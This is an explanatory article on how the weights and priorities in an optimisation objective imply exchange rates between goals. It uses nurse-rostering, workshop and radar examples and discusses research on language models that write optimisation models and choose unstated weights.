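# Reporting the exchange rates implied by an optimiser's objective

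## What an objective function says about trade-offs

Mathematical optimisation uses a computer to find the best choice among more possibilities than anyone could compare by hand. Hospitals use it to draw up rosters, factories to plan production, and delivery firms to lay out routes. Usually several goals matter, and they conflict. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives*, a manual page for a commercial solver (the program that does the searching), gives two typical cases: a factory that wants high profits and few late orders, and a workforce planner who wants to staff shifts fully and respect workers' preferences. To settle on one plan, the solver needs a rule for how much of one goal to give up for more of another. That rule is a formula with numbers in it, and whoever runs the solver with those numbers commits to a view of what each goal is worth.

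### The parts of a model, in one small roster

A fictional clinic is drawing up next week's roster. The *decision variables* are what the planner can choose, here who works which shift. A *hard constraint* is a rule that every acceptable plan must satisfy. Here, each shift must have a nurse, and no nurse can work two shifts at the same time. The *objective function* is the single number that the solver tries to minimise or maximise. If the clinic cared only about money, this number would be the wage bill. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, write such problems in the standard form "minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0", where x stands for all the decision variables, f₀ for the objective and each fᵢ for a constraint.

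The clinic's nurses have asked to skip three eight-hour night shifts, 24 hours in total. Their request is a *soft constraint*, a preference that a plan may violate with a penalty in the objective. The clinic can honour it by hiring agency nurses, who cost more than its own staff. The premium rises with each hour because the clinic hires the cheapest agency nurses first. Suppose that covering h hours this way adds 2h² dollars to the wage bill. Ten hours then add $200, and all 24 add $1,152. The violation, v, is the number of hours the nurses still work against their wishes, so v = 24 − h.

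A *weight* is the coefficient that multiplies one goal in the objective function, which allows hours to be added to dollars. The weight times the violation is a *penalty term*, the part of the objective that increases with the violation of a soft constraint. With a weight of 40, the solver minimises the wage bill plus 40v, where v is the violation in hours.

### Adding goals up, or ranking them

Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, a paper on getting language models to write optimisation models, give the general version of that sum, the weighted-penalty form:

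minimise f₀(x) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(x), with every wᵢ ≥ 0, subject to hⱼ(x) ≤ 0

Here f₀ is a base objective such as cost, vᵢ measures how badly the plan violates preference i (zero if it satisfies the preference), wᵢ is the weight on that violation, and the hⱼ are the hard constraints. Because the objective adds f₀ and the weighted violations together, a large enough gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. One more hour of unwanted night work adds 40 to the clinic's total, and a $40 saving on wages subtracts 40. An *exchange rate* is how much of one goal offsets one unit of another, with both measured in natural units. Here it is $40 an hour. The sum also sets exchange rates between preferences. If a second penalty added 20 for each late change to the roster, avoiding two late changes would offset one more hour of night work, though nobody may ever have compared the two.

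Economists call the exchange rate at a given point the *marginal rate of substitution*. It equals the ratio of the objective's slopes in the two goals. If F is the objective, c is cost and v is hours, the rate is (∂F/∂v) ÷ (∂F/∂c), which here is 40 ÷ 1. The rate is the same everywhere if the objective is a sum of weight-times-violation terms, but it varies under other penalties. For example, if 2v² replaces 40v, the rate becomes 4v dollars an hour, which is $96 when the nurses work 24 unwanted hours and $4 when they work one.

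The *lexicographic* form does away with the overall sum and ranks the goals:

lexicographically minimise ( V₁(x), …, V_K(x), f₀(x) ), subject to the same hard constraints

Each V is the sum of the violations of the preferences in one priority tier. The solver makes V₁ as small as it can, then V₂ without worsening V₁, and so on down to cost. No gain on a lower goal makes up for a loss on a higher one. Timefold's scheduling solver ranks hard constraints above soft ones in this way. According to its documentation, *Constraints and score*, a plan that breaks 1,000,000 soft constraints and no hard ones beats a plan that breaks one hard constraint and no soft ones.

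Strict ranking still implies some exchange rates. Goel and colleagues add the violations within a tier without weights, so an hour of night work and a missed weekend in the same tier trade one for one. Gurobi lets the user loosen the ranking with a tolerance. If the lowest achievable value of the first objective is 100 and the tolerance is 20, the second pass may pick any plan that scores 120 or lower on the first.

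For the clinic, the choice of form and weight moves the roster a long way:

| Objective | Hours bought out | Unwanted hours left | Added to the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost first, then the request | 0 | 24 | $0 |
| Weight of $20 an hour | 5 | 19 | $50 |
| Weight of $40 an hour | 10 | 14 | $200 |
| Weight of $60 an hour | 15 | 9 | $450 |
| Request first, then cost | 24 | 0 | $1,152 |

Any weight of $96 or more gives the same roster as the last row. Modellers sometimes use a huge weight in place of strict priority, a practice that Timefold calls "score folding" and warns against. In the clinic, it would stop working the first week that an hour of agency cover cost more than the weight.

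### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The rate in the objective comes from the formula alone. Anyone who can read the model can work it out before the solver runs, and the rate would still be $40 an hour even if there were no agency nurses to hire.

The cost of removing one more hour from the current plan is separate from the exchange rate in the objective. It is determined by agency prices, headcount and labour law. Miettinen, in a treatise on optimisation with several objectives, calls it the trade-off rate and notes that the decision maker "cannot affect it". After the clinic has bought out h hours, its trade-off rate is 4h dollars an hour, or $20 after five hours and $60 after fifteen.

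Another rate is the one the stakeholders hold, meaning the swap that the nurses, the manager or the patients would accept as fair. Miettinen reserves the term "marginal rate of substitution" for this rate. An objective function has such a rate only in the sense that its formula represents somebody's preferences, and it may represent them badly. Different people can weigh the same outcomes differently, and they do not necessarily have a precise figure in mind. Miettinen considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person to write down the function behind her own preferences, and allows for a band of indifference in place of the theory's sharp line. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, add that preferences evolve as people learn what is attainable. A nurse who values an hour at $60 may well value it differently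 after seeing the rosters.

On a graph with unwanted hours (v) along the bottom and the addition to the wage bill up the side, the best achievable plans form a curve, the *Pareto frontier*, along which nobody can improve one goal without worsening the other. The curve starts at 0 hours and $1,152, drops steeply, and flattens out until it reaches 24 hours and $0. On any straight line that falls by $40 for each extra hour, all the points have the same total of cost plus 40v. If we slide such a line towards the bottom-left corner, keeping its slope, until it only just touches the curve, it touches at 14 hours and $200, which is the plan the solver returns. Boyd and Lall draw the same picture in *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, with the weight setting the slope of the line.

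At the point of contact the ruler and the curve have the same slope, so the rate in the objective and the feasible rate are both $40. If the rates differed, the plan would not be the best one. If the clinic could remove another hour for $30, doing so would cut the total by 10. If the last hour it removed had cost $50, restoring it would also cut the total by 10. Miettinen gives the same tangency condition for a smooth frontier, with the decision maker's own value function in place of the objective.

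This argument doesn't take the nurses' preferences into account. If they would forgo $60 of pay to avoid an hour, the best plan for them is the one at 9 hours and $450. A manager who values the hour at $20 would choose 19 hours and $50. The agreement between the first two rates is therefore no evidence that $40 is right. With a weight of 60, the solver would have chosen the plan where an hour costs $60, and the two rates would have agreed just as closely. An analyst can't support the weight by reading $40 off the chosen plan, because the weight determined that figure.

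Real rosters change in larger steps than this curve, so the match is less exact. Suppose the agency sells only whole eight-hour shifts. With a weight of 40, the solver buys one shift and leaves 16 unwanted hours. Dropping that shift would save $128, or $16 an hour, and adding a second would cost $384, or $48 an hour. Every weight between 16 and 48 gives this same roster, so the roster shows only a range for the weight, and the exact figure has to come from the formula.

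### What a language model settles when it writes the model

Writing the formula used to be a specialist's job. A manager can now describe the problem in plain language and have a language model write it, a task researchers call *autoformulation*. In the system that Goel and colleagues built, the language model turns the request into a structured outline with the decision variables, the hard constraints, the soft constraints and their priorities. A conventional program checks the outline and compiles it into solver code by fixed rules, and the solver finds the plan. Every judgement about what matters is therefore made when the language model writes the outline, including whether "the nurses would rather not work nights" is a rule or a preference, whether preferences are summed or ranked, and what weights they get if they are summed.

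The request may well leave out the weights. In their nurse-rostering problems, Goel and colleagues replaced the published weights with phrases such as "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers", so any method that used weights had to supply its own. Such phrases show which preference is stronger but don't specify the ratio between them.

Wording that sounds exact can still leave the exchange rates between measures open. Wall and MacKenzie (2015), in *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, a textbook chapter on defence spending, consider the purchase of a radar with six measures of quality that the decision maker calls equally important. On one reading, each measure gets a weight of 1/6. But three of the measures describe performance and only one describes availability, so performance as a whole counts three times as much as availability, and Wall and MacKenzie say the analyst should ask whether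 the decision maker really believes that. On the other reading, broad headings such as performance and availability get equal weights. Availability then gets 1/3 and the radar's range 1/9, so availability counts three times as much as range, whereas the first reading weights them equally.

A weight left blank still sets an exchange rate. Gurobi gives an objective a weight of 1.0 and a priority of 0 unless the modeller sets them, so two objectives left at these defaults trade one for one in whatever units the model uses. For the clinic, that rate is a dollar an hour, which would buy the nurses 15 minutes. If the model kept wages in thousands of dollars, the rate would be $1,000 an hour, which would buy out all 24.

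Miettinen points out that every plan on the frontier is mathematically as good a solution as any other, and that choosing among them takes information that the goals themselves do not contain. On a curve like the clinic's, raising the weight from zero covers the whole frontier. Picking a weight may look like a technical setting, but it also picks a plan, including how many nights the nurses work so that the clinic can save money. Miettinen distinguishes the analyst, who handles the mathematics and may be a computer program, from the decision maker, whose preferences settle the choice, and a language model that fills in a missing weight takes on both roles.

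Timefold advises developers not to spend time discussing weights at the start of a project, arguing that an inaccurate weight does less damage than a mediocre algorithm. It also recommends giving users a screen where they can change the weights themselves, and its *Adjusting constraints at runtime* explains that good weights often come from negotiation between stakeholders and several rounds of trying. This advice seems sound for a team that knows the weights are there, but stakeholders can't negotiate or adjust a weight in generated code until someone finds it.

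### The steps of the task

The steps for finding an objective's implied exchange rate and reporting it to the people it affects follow an order, because each step needs the result of the one before.

1. Find every weight, penalty, priority level and default in the model, including those that the request never mentioned.
2. Convert them into exchange rates in natural units. This takes a *unit of account*, one goal that serves as the measure for all the others. It is usually money, and Miettinen recommends a goal whose units the decision maker knows well. Hard limits get a figure as well, the *shadow price*, which is the change in the best attainable objective value when the limit moves by one unit.
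3. Check the rates against the plans that the solver picks, because a formula can contain mistakes and a rate on paper may have no effect on any plan within reach.
4. State the rates in sentences that the people affected can understand, such as "this roster treats an hour of unwanted night work as worth $40".
5. Let those people contest the statement. If the nurses and the manager settle on $60, the weight changes and the solver runs again, and on the smooth curve above the nurses work 9 unwanted hours instead of 14.

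## Finding the weights a language model chose

Suppose the clinic's manager types: "Every shift needs a nurse. Keep the wage bill down, try to spare the nurses the nights they asked to skip, and avoid late changes to the roster if you can." A language model replies with a page of code. The analyst first lists every number and rule in the code that can affect which roster is chosen, and notes whether each one came from the request, came from the data or was made up by the language model.

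| Entry in the code | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse on each shift | hard constraint | request |
| Agency prices | price list | data |
| At most five shifts per nurse | hard constraint | language model |
| Weight on unwanted night hours | 40 | language model |
| Weight on late changes | 20 | language model |
| Divisor on the wage bill | 1 | language model |
| Priority level of every goal | 0 | solver default |

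One of these seven entries came from the request and another from the data. The solver's default counts as invented, because the manager never saw it and the language model could have overridden it.

A weight can come partly from the request and partly from the model. "Try to spare the nurses" supports having a penalty for unwanted nights, but it doesn't support setting that penalty at 40. It helps to note whether the request establishes that a goal matters, that it matters more than another goal, or how much more it matters.

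Some of the numbers that set the exchange rates are outside the line that defines the objective. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) scheduled appointments at an outpatient clinic. Before applying any weights, they divided patients' total waiting time by 120 minutes and the provider's idle time and overtime by 60. They point out that the schedule depends on these divisors as well as on the weights.

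How a model counts violations also belongs on the list. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a planner divides 29 crew-days among four kinds of habitat work, each of which must get at least one day. The top wish is for erosion control and wetland repair to get at least 21 days between them. Three lower wishes are tied: use all 29 days, give native planting at least 10, and give trails at least 10. The solver gave wetland repair 26 days and the other three kinds of work one day each. The model counted each wish only as met or missed, so one day of planting scored the same as seven would have.

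Most solvers can write the finished model to a text file. If the code calculates a coefficient by multiplying several factors, the file contains the final value, but the analyst still needs the code to see where the factors came from.

ASTOR, Goel and colleagues' system, makes part of this easier. In its structured outline, each soft constraint has fields for its weight, its priority, its measure of violation and, optionally, the words in the request that it is based on. When a problem comes with a data file, the language model leaves the file's values blank and a program fills them in later, so any number already in the outline came from the request or from the language model. The quoted words still need checking, because they may support a weight's rank but not its size, as when "strongly prefers" appears next to a weight of 86.

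The analyst should also trace each sentence of the request to the code, because an inventory that starts from the code can't include anything missing from it. On 435 conventional problems with only hard constraints, Goel and colleagues found that plain code generation returned 47 values better than the true optimum and 22 that were worse. A value better than the true optimum usually means that the code left out a constraint.

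### What hidden weights cost in a test

Goel and colleagues used SoftOR, a set of 355 problems in plain language, to test how well language models handle preferences. The task is to plan a trip in 180 of them, to pick the option that meets the most wishes in 85, and to respect a ranking of wishes with up to five levels in 75. These 340 problems have lexicographic objectives, so they can be solved without weights. The other 15 are nurse-rostering problems with weighted penalties.

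The comparison covered six methods, mostly with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the language model and the newer 3.8 Flash for the rosters. In the direct method, the language model answers without a solver. In plain code generation, it writes a solver program in one go, and in chain-of-thought it first works out a mathematical model. ORThought and Chain-of-Experts divide the work among several language-model agents. ASTOR uses one request and the structured outline. An answer counts as correct if its value matches that of the best possible plan.

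| Method | All 355 problems | Rosters correct, weights hidden | Rosters correct, weights supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.7% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| ORThought | 80.0% | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Chain-of-thought | 81.4% | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Plain code generation | 83.7% | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 84.8% | 7 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| ASTOR | 88.5% | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

ASTOR's lead depends on the language model. On a sample of 45 SoftOR problems, ASTOR and plain code generation both scored 80.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, ASTOR scored 26.7% and plain code generation scored 44.4%.

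The language model had to invent weights for the nurse rosters. The published problems set penalties of 1, 2 or 3 points for refusing a nurse's shift request, depending on how strong the request is, 100 for each nurse missing from a shift and 1 for each nurse too many. The language model received only phrases in place of these numbers. Requests ranged from "slightly prefers" to "strongly prefers", and understaffing was described as "far more serious" than overstaffing. The researchers' instructions in the prompt were that any penalties had to be "inferred from text and instantiated yourself". The solver built each roster with the invented weights, and the researchers then scored it with the published ones.

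With the weights hidden, plain code generation reached the published optimum on 9 of the 15 problems. Of the other six rosters, five were one point over and one was two points over, where one point is the penalty for refusing one slight request. In a second run, with the weights supplied, it reached the optimum on 14 problems and failed to produce a valid roster on the last. The other solver-based methods followed the same pattern, and once they had the weights, each attempt either reached the optimum or failed outright. The guessed weights therefore probably explain the small gaps in the first run.

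Guessing the weights did little harm to the scores here, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. On six of the problems, all five solver-based methods reached the optimum without seeing the weights, which is expected if many different weights lead to the same roster. A model that reads "far more serious" is also likely to set a very large penalty for understaffing, which settles the biggest item in the score. The score is a total, so a small gap in it can hide a swap between people. Refusing one "strongly prefers" request to grant one "prefers" request adds a single point, even though one nurse loses a shift she badly wanted and another gains one.

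The score also depends only on the roster. A program with odd weights passes if they happen to produce an optimal plan, but it could go wrong the next month when the requests are different. An inventory is therefore still needed even when a program scores well on SoftOR.

### Words fix an order and leave the rate open

The published weights have no special claim to be correct. Goel and colleagues remark that 3, 14, 86 and 1592 would put the preferences in the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 100. The two sets agree with every word of the request, yet they set very different exchange rates:

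| | Published set | Alternative set |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers | 1 | 3 |
| Prefers | 2 | 14 |
| Strongly prefers | 3 | 86 |
| One nurse missing ("far more serious") | 100 | 1,592 |
| Slight requests that offset one strong request | 3 | 28.7 |
| Strong requests that offset one missing nurse | 33.3 | 18.5 |

Suppose the solver can grant either one nurse's strong request or the slight requests of ten colleagues. Under the published set, the penalty is 10 points for refusing the ten and 3 for refusing the one, so the solver grants the ten slight requests. Under the alternative set, the penalties are 30 and 86, so it grants the strong request instead. The two sets lead to different choices whenever one strong request competes with between 4 and 28 slight ones.

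Staffing moves in the opposite direction. The published set leaves a shift one nurse short only if doing so satisfies at least 34 strong requests, whereas the alternative set does so for 19. The alternative set therefore protects staffing less against strong requests, although it protects staffing more against slight ones. A reader who saw only that the understaffing penalty had risen from 100 to 1,592 would probably guess that it protects staffing better in both cases.

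When the objective also includes a quantity to keep low, such as hours worked, the ratios between the preference weights aren't enough to determine the solution. Goel and colleagues give the example of Alice, a nurse who must work at least two eight-hour shifts in a week. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, and her manager wants to keep her hours down. Suppose the solver minimises her hours plus a weight of 3 for each strong preference it misses and 1 for each slight one. It gives her only Monday and Tuesday, because Thursday would add eight hours to save one point. Multiplying both weights by ten keeps their ratio the same, but Thursday now saves ten points for eight hours, so Alice works it.

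Reading "slightly prefers" more closely would not tell the analyst whether Alice should work on Thursday. The figure has to come from a person. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews some conversational tools that ask users about their preferences while building the model. If the user was not asked, the inventory should record that the order of preference came from the request and the exchange rate came from the language model.

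### Errors in the structure of the model

Goel and colleagues also found errors in how the models combined the goals. These errors can change an exchange rate more than any weight does and, unlike a wrong weight, don't appear in the code as a number.

In the travel problems, ASTOR mistakenly turned 17 of 124 preferences into hard constraints and 5 of 116 requirements into preferences. In one of the ranking problems, about a makerspace, the request described its top wish as "the one thing we will not trade", and ASTOR also made that a hard constraint. A hard constraint has no finite exchange rate, because the solver must satisfy it regardless of the effect on other goals. With the same mistake at the clinic, the solver would buy out every unwanted hour, whatever the manager thought an hour was worth.

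The harm was limited in this test, since 11 of the 17 hardened preferences did not affect whether the answer was correct and none of the softened requirements caused a failure. The counts also depend on the rule Goel and colleagues used to sort the travel requests, which treats "must" as a requirement, "should" or "plan to" as a strong preference, and "would like" as a weak one. The rule is based on linguistic theory, but a manager in a hurry may well use "should" for a requirement.

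In other errors, ASTOR turned a strict ranking into a sum. Five of its six wrong answers on the ranking problems came from adding cost to the preferences when the request ranked cost below them. One buyer listed five equally important wishes for a laptop and said that the cheaper machine should win, which made price a tie-breaker. ASTOR added price to the wishes, so the chosen laptop met three of them although another met four. The sum put a price on each wish, even though the buyer's ranking implied that no saving could make up for losing one.

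The sixth wrong answer reversed the ranking. The request, about a service vehicle, used the pattern "we would sooner run without X than without Y", which makes Y more important, but ASTOR put X first. All the numbers in such a model can look reasonable, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the priorities with the original sentence.

Plain code generation made a different kind of error on the ranking problems. In five of its eight wrong answers, it satisfied the right preferences but didn't pick the cheapest plan that did so, because it left cost out when choosing among those plans.

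Before recording a goal's number, an inventory therefore has to record whether the goal is a hard constraint, a level in a ranking or a term in a sum, and which words justify treating it that way.

### Several models from one request

If the request doesn't fix a weight, a second run may produce a different one. Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026) make use of this variation in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*. In their method, a language model writes many candidate models for one request, and the method calculates how probable each candidate was as an output. The language model then scores the candidates separately, as an evaluator. Starting with the highest score, the method adds candidates to a shortlist until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α, where the user sets α. A person then chooses from the shortlist.

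The method's guarantee assumes a true human ranking of the candidates. If the evaluator reproduces that ranking, a shortlist of k candidates contains exactly the best k. Even with a useless evaluator, the shortlist contains more than a fraction (1 − 2α)/k of the best k for any α below one half, provided the generator gives better candidates higher probability. With α = 0.1 and k = 8, that is more than 10% of the best eight, which means at least one of them.

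In the experiment, a small language model generated 50 candidates for each of 25 problems. A stronger model, given the correct solutions, judged them without human involvement. Straitouri and colleagues compared the worst candidate on each shortlist with the worst of an equally large random selection, for sizes from two to eight, and the shortlists consistently did better.

These problems had known answers, so a candidate that reached a different answer was wrong. But when nobody has specified the weights, several candidates can be faithful to the request and still favour different people. The assumption of a single human ranking also fails, because the clinic's nurses and their manager value an hour differently and would rank its candidate models in different orders.

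For an inventory, the useful part of the idea is running the same request several times. If three runs of the clinic's request gave weights of 20, 40 and 60, the number of unwanted hours would depend on which run the manager used. An analyst should compare the weights before any evaluator filters the candidates, since the filter may remove the variation. If a weight changes between runs, the request did not fix it, but a constant weight is weaker evidence that the request did, because a language model can repeat the same arbitrary number every time.

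It is still unclear how much generated weights vary in practice. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured this in generated optimisation code. Goel and colleagues ran each problem once, at the setting that makes a language model's output most repeatable, but one of their results is an indirect sign of variation. On the fourteenth roster, with the weights hidden, plain code generation ended one point over the optimum and ASTOR four points over, and both reached the optimum when given the weights. The two methods may have generated different weights from the same text, although two rosters that are equally good under one set of weights could also score differently under the published set.

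Related work gives reasons to expect variation but does not measure it in an objective. *Doc2AHP* (2026) assumes that numbers taken directly from a language model are unstable and adds a procedure to correct them. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns a standard way of deriving weights from pairwise comparisons, notes that many studies omit systematic consistency checks. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) repeated a prompt five times for each language model, but it compared statistical models of how people choose. In *BBOWP-Bench*, Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues (2026) asked language models to set the ranges an optimiser should search and found that the models often struggled when the description gave less information.

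Boresta and colleagues made the closest measurement by asking for weights directly. They had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, play three roles at the outpatient clinic and rate the importance of waiting, idle time and overtime from 1 to 9, 20 times for each role and situation. After the three roles exchanged arguments, the average weights for waiting and overtime were 0.493 and 0.323 when the prompt described long waits, and 0.405 and 0.418 when it described heavy overtime. For the same seven patients, the first set of weights led to a schedule with 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime, and the second led to one with 50 minutes of waiting and 6 of overtime.

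That shift might be reasonable, since priorities can depend on circumstances. To see whether the remaining spread mattered, Boresta and colleagues compared the schedule that is best for the average weights with the one that has the best worst-case result across the observed range of weights. The two schedules differed in 10 of 16 cases, and in 5 of 6 cases in a second study, of an emergency department. These figures overstate the instability between runs, because the range for the clinic includes intended differences between the roles, and in the emergency department the worst-case method can select a plan that no fixed weight would select.

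In the emergency-department study, the language models chose between pairs of plans, and their choices depended largely on which plan came first. The plans' waiting times and opening hours helped to predict choices on new pairs for only two of the six combinations of language model and role. Asking a language model whether it prefers a weight of 40 to one of 60 is no substitute for tracing the 40 to a source in the request or the data, because the answer could change if the question put 60 first.

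## Converting weights into exchange rates

Once the analyst has listed the weights, the next job is to work out how much of each goal the objective gives up for another. Take a fictional workshop with 25 staff. Each week a solver plans its shifts and orders by minimising this objective, which a language model wrote:

0.5 × cost/$10,000 + 0.1 × lost satisfaction points/50 + 0.4 × late orders/20

Cost is the week's spending. Workers score their shifts, and the lost satisfaction points are the total marks withheld by all 25 of them. The formula divides each goal by its *normalisation range* (10,000, 50 or 20) so that goals in different units can be added.

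The conversion takes four steps.

1. Put each goal in natural units, meaning units that people can count, such as dollars, points and orders. If the code keeps cost in thousands of dollars, convert it back.
2. Divide each goal's weight by its normalisation range. The result is the goal's slope, the amount that one more unit adds to the objective.
3. Choose the unit of account, here the dollar.
4. Divide every slope by the slope of the unit of account.

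| Goal | Weight | Range | Slope (weight ÷ range) | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | $10,000 | 0.00005 per dollar | $1 |
| Lost satisfaction | 0.1 | 50 points | 0.002 per point | $40 |
| Late orders | 0.4 | 20 orders | 0.02 per order | $400 |

Under this objective, one point of satisfaction is worth $40 and one late order is worth $400. One late order is therefore worth ten points, a rate the manager may never have considered.

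The ratio of slopes that gave the clinic's rate works for any objective F. If xᵢ and xₖ are two goals in natural units, one unit of goal i is worth

(∂F/∂xᵢ) ÷ (∂F/∂xₖ)

units of goal k. Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes and everything else stays put. For a weighted sum, with weights w and ranges R, this becomes (wᵢ/Rᵢ) ÷ (wₖ/Rₖ). If the objective rewards one goal and charges for the other, the ratio comes out negative and the analyst drops the sign. A negative weight in the code need not be a mistake, because Gurobi can't maximise one objective while minimising another in the same model, and modellers get round this by giving one of them a negative weight.

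The analyst can test the result by scoring two made-up plans. Both ship 3 orders late, but one costs $6,000 and loses 20 points, while the other costs $6,040 and loses 19. Both score exactly 0.4, so the rate of $40 per point is right. A mix of outcomes at which two options get the same score is called an *indifference point*. If the scores had differed, the analyst would have missed a term or a divisor in the code.

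Choosing another unit of account does not change the trade-offs. In points, a late order is worth 10 and a dollar is worth 1/40. Timefold's *Balancing different optimization goals* argues against asking users to price every goal in money, because fairness and well-being are hard to price and users would still have to try out their figures and adjust them. It calls the exercise very similar to choosing weights. This is a fair objection to setting weights by pricing goals in money. But if the two exercises are so similar, a finished set of weights already implies prices, and someone has to work them out before people can object to them.

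Timefold's scoring can add kilometres, minutes and numbers of employees, and every constraint starts with a weight of 1. If one constraint counts kilometres driven and another counts minutes of overtime, those default weights make a minute of overtime count the same as a kilometre of driving. For a firm that pays 50 cents a kilometre, that is $30 for an hour of overtime, on top of any overtime pay that the objective counts elsewhere. A manager can judge that figure much more easily than two weights of 1.

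### Why a weight does not measure importance

A manager who sees weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 will probably conclude that cost is five times as important as satisfaction. Suppose a developer then changes the cost range from $10,000 to $20,000 and leaves the weights alone. The slope for cost halves, so the value of a satisfaction point doubles to $80 and that of a late order doubles to $800. Anyone who compares only the weights will see no change. A late order is still worth ten points, because the ranges for satisfaction and late orders haven't changed. To keep the old dollar rates, the developer would have had to double the weight on cost as well.

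The weights are misleading in the same way for the outpatient clinic that Boresta and colleagues studied. In the situation with long waits, a minute of overtime counted as much as about 1.3 minutes of waiting, even though the average weight on waiting was higher, because the divisor for waiting was twice as large as the one for overtime.

*Optimization Toolbox*, an old guide to MATLAB's optimisation software, warns that weights may not match the relative importance of the goals. This applies to equal weights too, as the clinic's default rate of a dollar an hour showed.

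In a linear term like the workshop's, the weight is the penalty for the whole normalisation range: 0.1 for 50 lost points, 0.4 for 20 late orders and 0.5 for $10,000. At that rate, 50 lost points are worth $2,000 and 20 late orders are worth $8,000. A manager can say whether 20 late orders are as bad as spending another $8,000, but she can't say how important late orders are without knowing how many are meant.

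*Swing weighting*, a method from decision analysis, asks the decision maker to compare improvements across each measure's full range. Wall and MacKenzie demonstrate it on the radar purchase. The decision maker imagines a radar with the worst level of each measure, which means no range, no communication links and no protection against jamming. She then says which single improvement from worst to best would help most. In this example, it is increasing the radar's range from 0 to 1,000 km, which gets 100 points. Going from no links to five gets 67 on the same scale, and protection against jamming gets 33. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of about 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

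These weights are meaningful only together with the ranges of their scales. If value rises evenly along each scale, one link is worth about 133 km. If the radars for sale have ranges between 250 and 700 km, and an analyst rescales the measure to that interval but keeps the weight of 1/2, one link is worth only 60 km. The rate changes even though the decision maker's preferences have not, because the analyst has applied her answer about a swing of 1,000 km to a swing of 450 km. Parnell and Trainor (2009), who taught systems engineering at West Point, include the fact that a weight depends on more than importance in their list of the field's challenging concepts.

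The choice of range can decide which option wins. Wall and MacKenzie give each radar an effectiveness score between 0 and 1. Keeping the two existing radars scores 0.752 and costs $23.9 million over their lifetime, while a new model called SkyRay scores 0.934 and costs $63.5 million. They value cost on a linear scale from $0 to $90 million. If the weights are 0.6 on effectiveness and 0.4 on cost, SkyRay's lead of 0.182 is worth $24.6 million, less than the extra $39.6 million it costs, so the existing radars win. If the cost scale ran to $180 million instead, with the same weights, the lead would be worth $49.1 million and SkyRay would win.

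### Terms without a constant rate

So far, each extra unit has changed the objective by the same amount. Many objectives contain terms that curve or jump, and a single exchange rate can't describe the whole of such a term.

Suppose the workshop's objective is in dollars and includes a penalty of $2 × s² for losing s satisfaction points. The exchange rate is then 4s dollars per point, so it rises with the loss, as it does with the clinic's squared penalty.

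| Points already lost | Rate at that point | Charge for the next whole point | Total charge so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | $22 | $50 |
| 10 | $40 | $42 | $200 |
| 20 | $80 | $82 | $800 |
| 30 | $120 | $122 | $1,800 |

A report on this term should give the rate at the current plan and at a few other values that plans might reach. "A point is worth $40 when the staff have lost 10 and $120 when they have lost 30" is short enough for most readers. Reporting only the average, $80, would hide that the rate triples. If points come only in whole numbers, it is better to quote the charge for losing one more.

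The exchange rate also depends on whether the formula squares the team's total loss or each worker's loss. If it squares the total, ten lost points cost $200 whoever loses them. If it squares each worker's loss and then adds the results, ten points cost $200 when one person loses them all and $20 when ten people lose one each. The second version pushes the solver to spread the losses out, and the report should say so.

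The slope formula gives a misleading answer when the objective has a threshold. Say the objective charges $500 if more than 10 orders are late and nothing otherwise. The eleventh late order costs $500 and all the others cost nothing, but the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, which would suggest that late orders are free. The report has to give the size of the jump and where it happens. Another common version charges $400 for each late order beyond ten, so the rate is $0 up to ten and $400 after that.

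A worst-case term penalises the loss of whoever is worst off. Suppose the penalty is $40 times the largest number of points that any one of 25 workers loses, and that Ana has lost the most, 12, while Ben has lost 9. Sparing Ana one point would reduce the penalty by $40, but Ben could lose three more points without increasing it. "One point is worth $40" would therefore be true for Ana and false for the other 24 workers, so the report has to specify whose point it means. If Ben had also lost 12, sparing only one of them would not reduce the penalty.

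When a term is logarithmic, each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the objective subtracts $800 × ln(a), where a is the staff's satisfaction score, a point is worth $40 at a score of 20 and $10 at a score of 80. Percentages are easier to report, because a 10% rise is worth about $76 from any starting score.

Wall and MacKenzie build a similar curve from a decision maker's answers. Their decision maker scores each additional 100 km of radar range, giving 10 for the first and 0.05 for the tenth. With the swing weights above and the five links counting equally, one link is worth about 74 km when the radar already reaches 200 km. Once the radar reaches 700 km, all 300 km left on the scale are worth less than one link. The even rate of 133 km per link would be wrong at both ranges.

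If the cost term is nonlinear, every dollar figure in the report depends on the level of spending, because the slope of the cost term is the denominator of each exchange rate. The analyst should then either quote the rates at a stated spending level or use a unit of account whose term is linear.

### Ranked goals

Suppose the workshop ranks late orders first, satisfaction second and cost last. In this lexicographic objective, a late order has no finite price in dollars. Writing "$1,000,000" to suggest a very high price would be an error, because it implies that saving $1,000,001 would justify one late order. The report should give the order of the goals and explain that the plan will prevent a late order at any cost the hard constraints allow.

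Gurobi combines goals that share a rank into a weighted sum, so these goals still have exchange rates and the usual conversion formula applies to them.

Reporting what the ranking cost in the actual plan is also useful. When the clinic from the opening example put the nurses' request first, it bought out all 24 hours, and the last hour cost $94. That figure came from agency prices, and under the same ranking the clinic would have bought out that hour even at $940.

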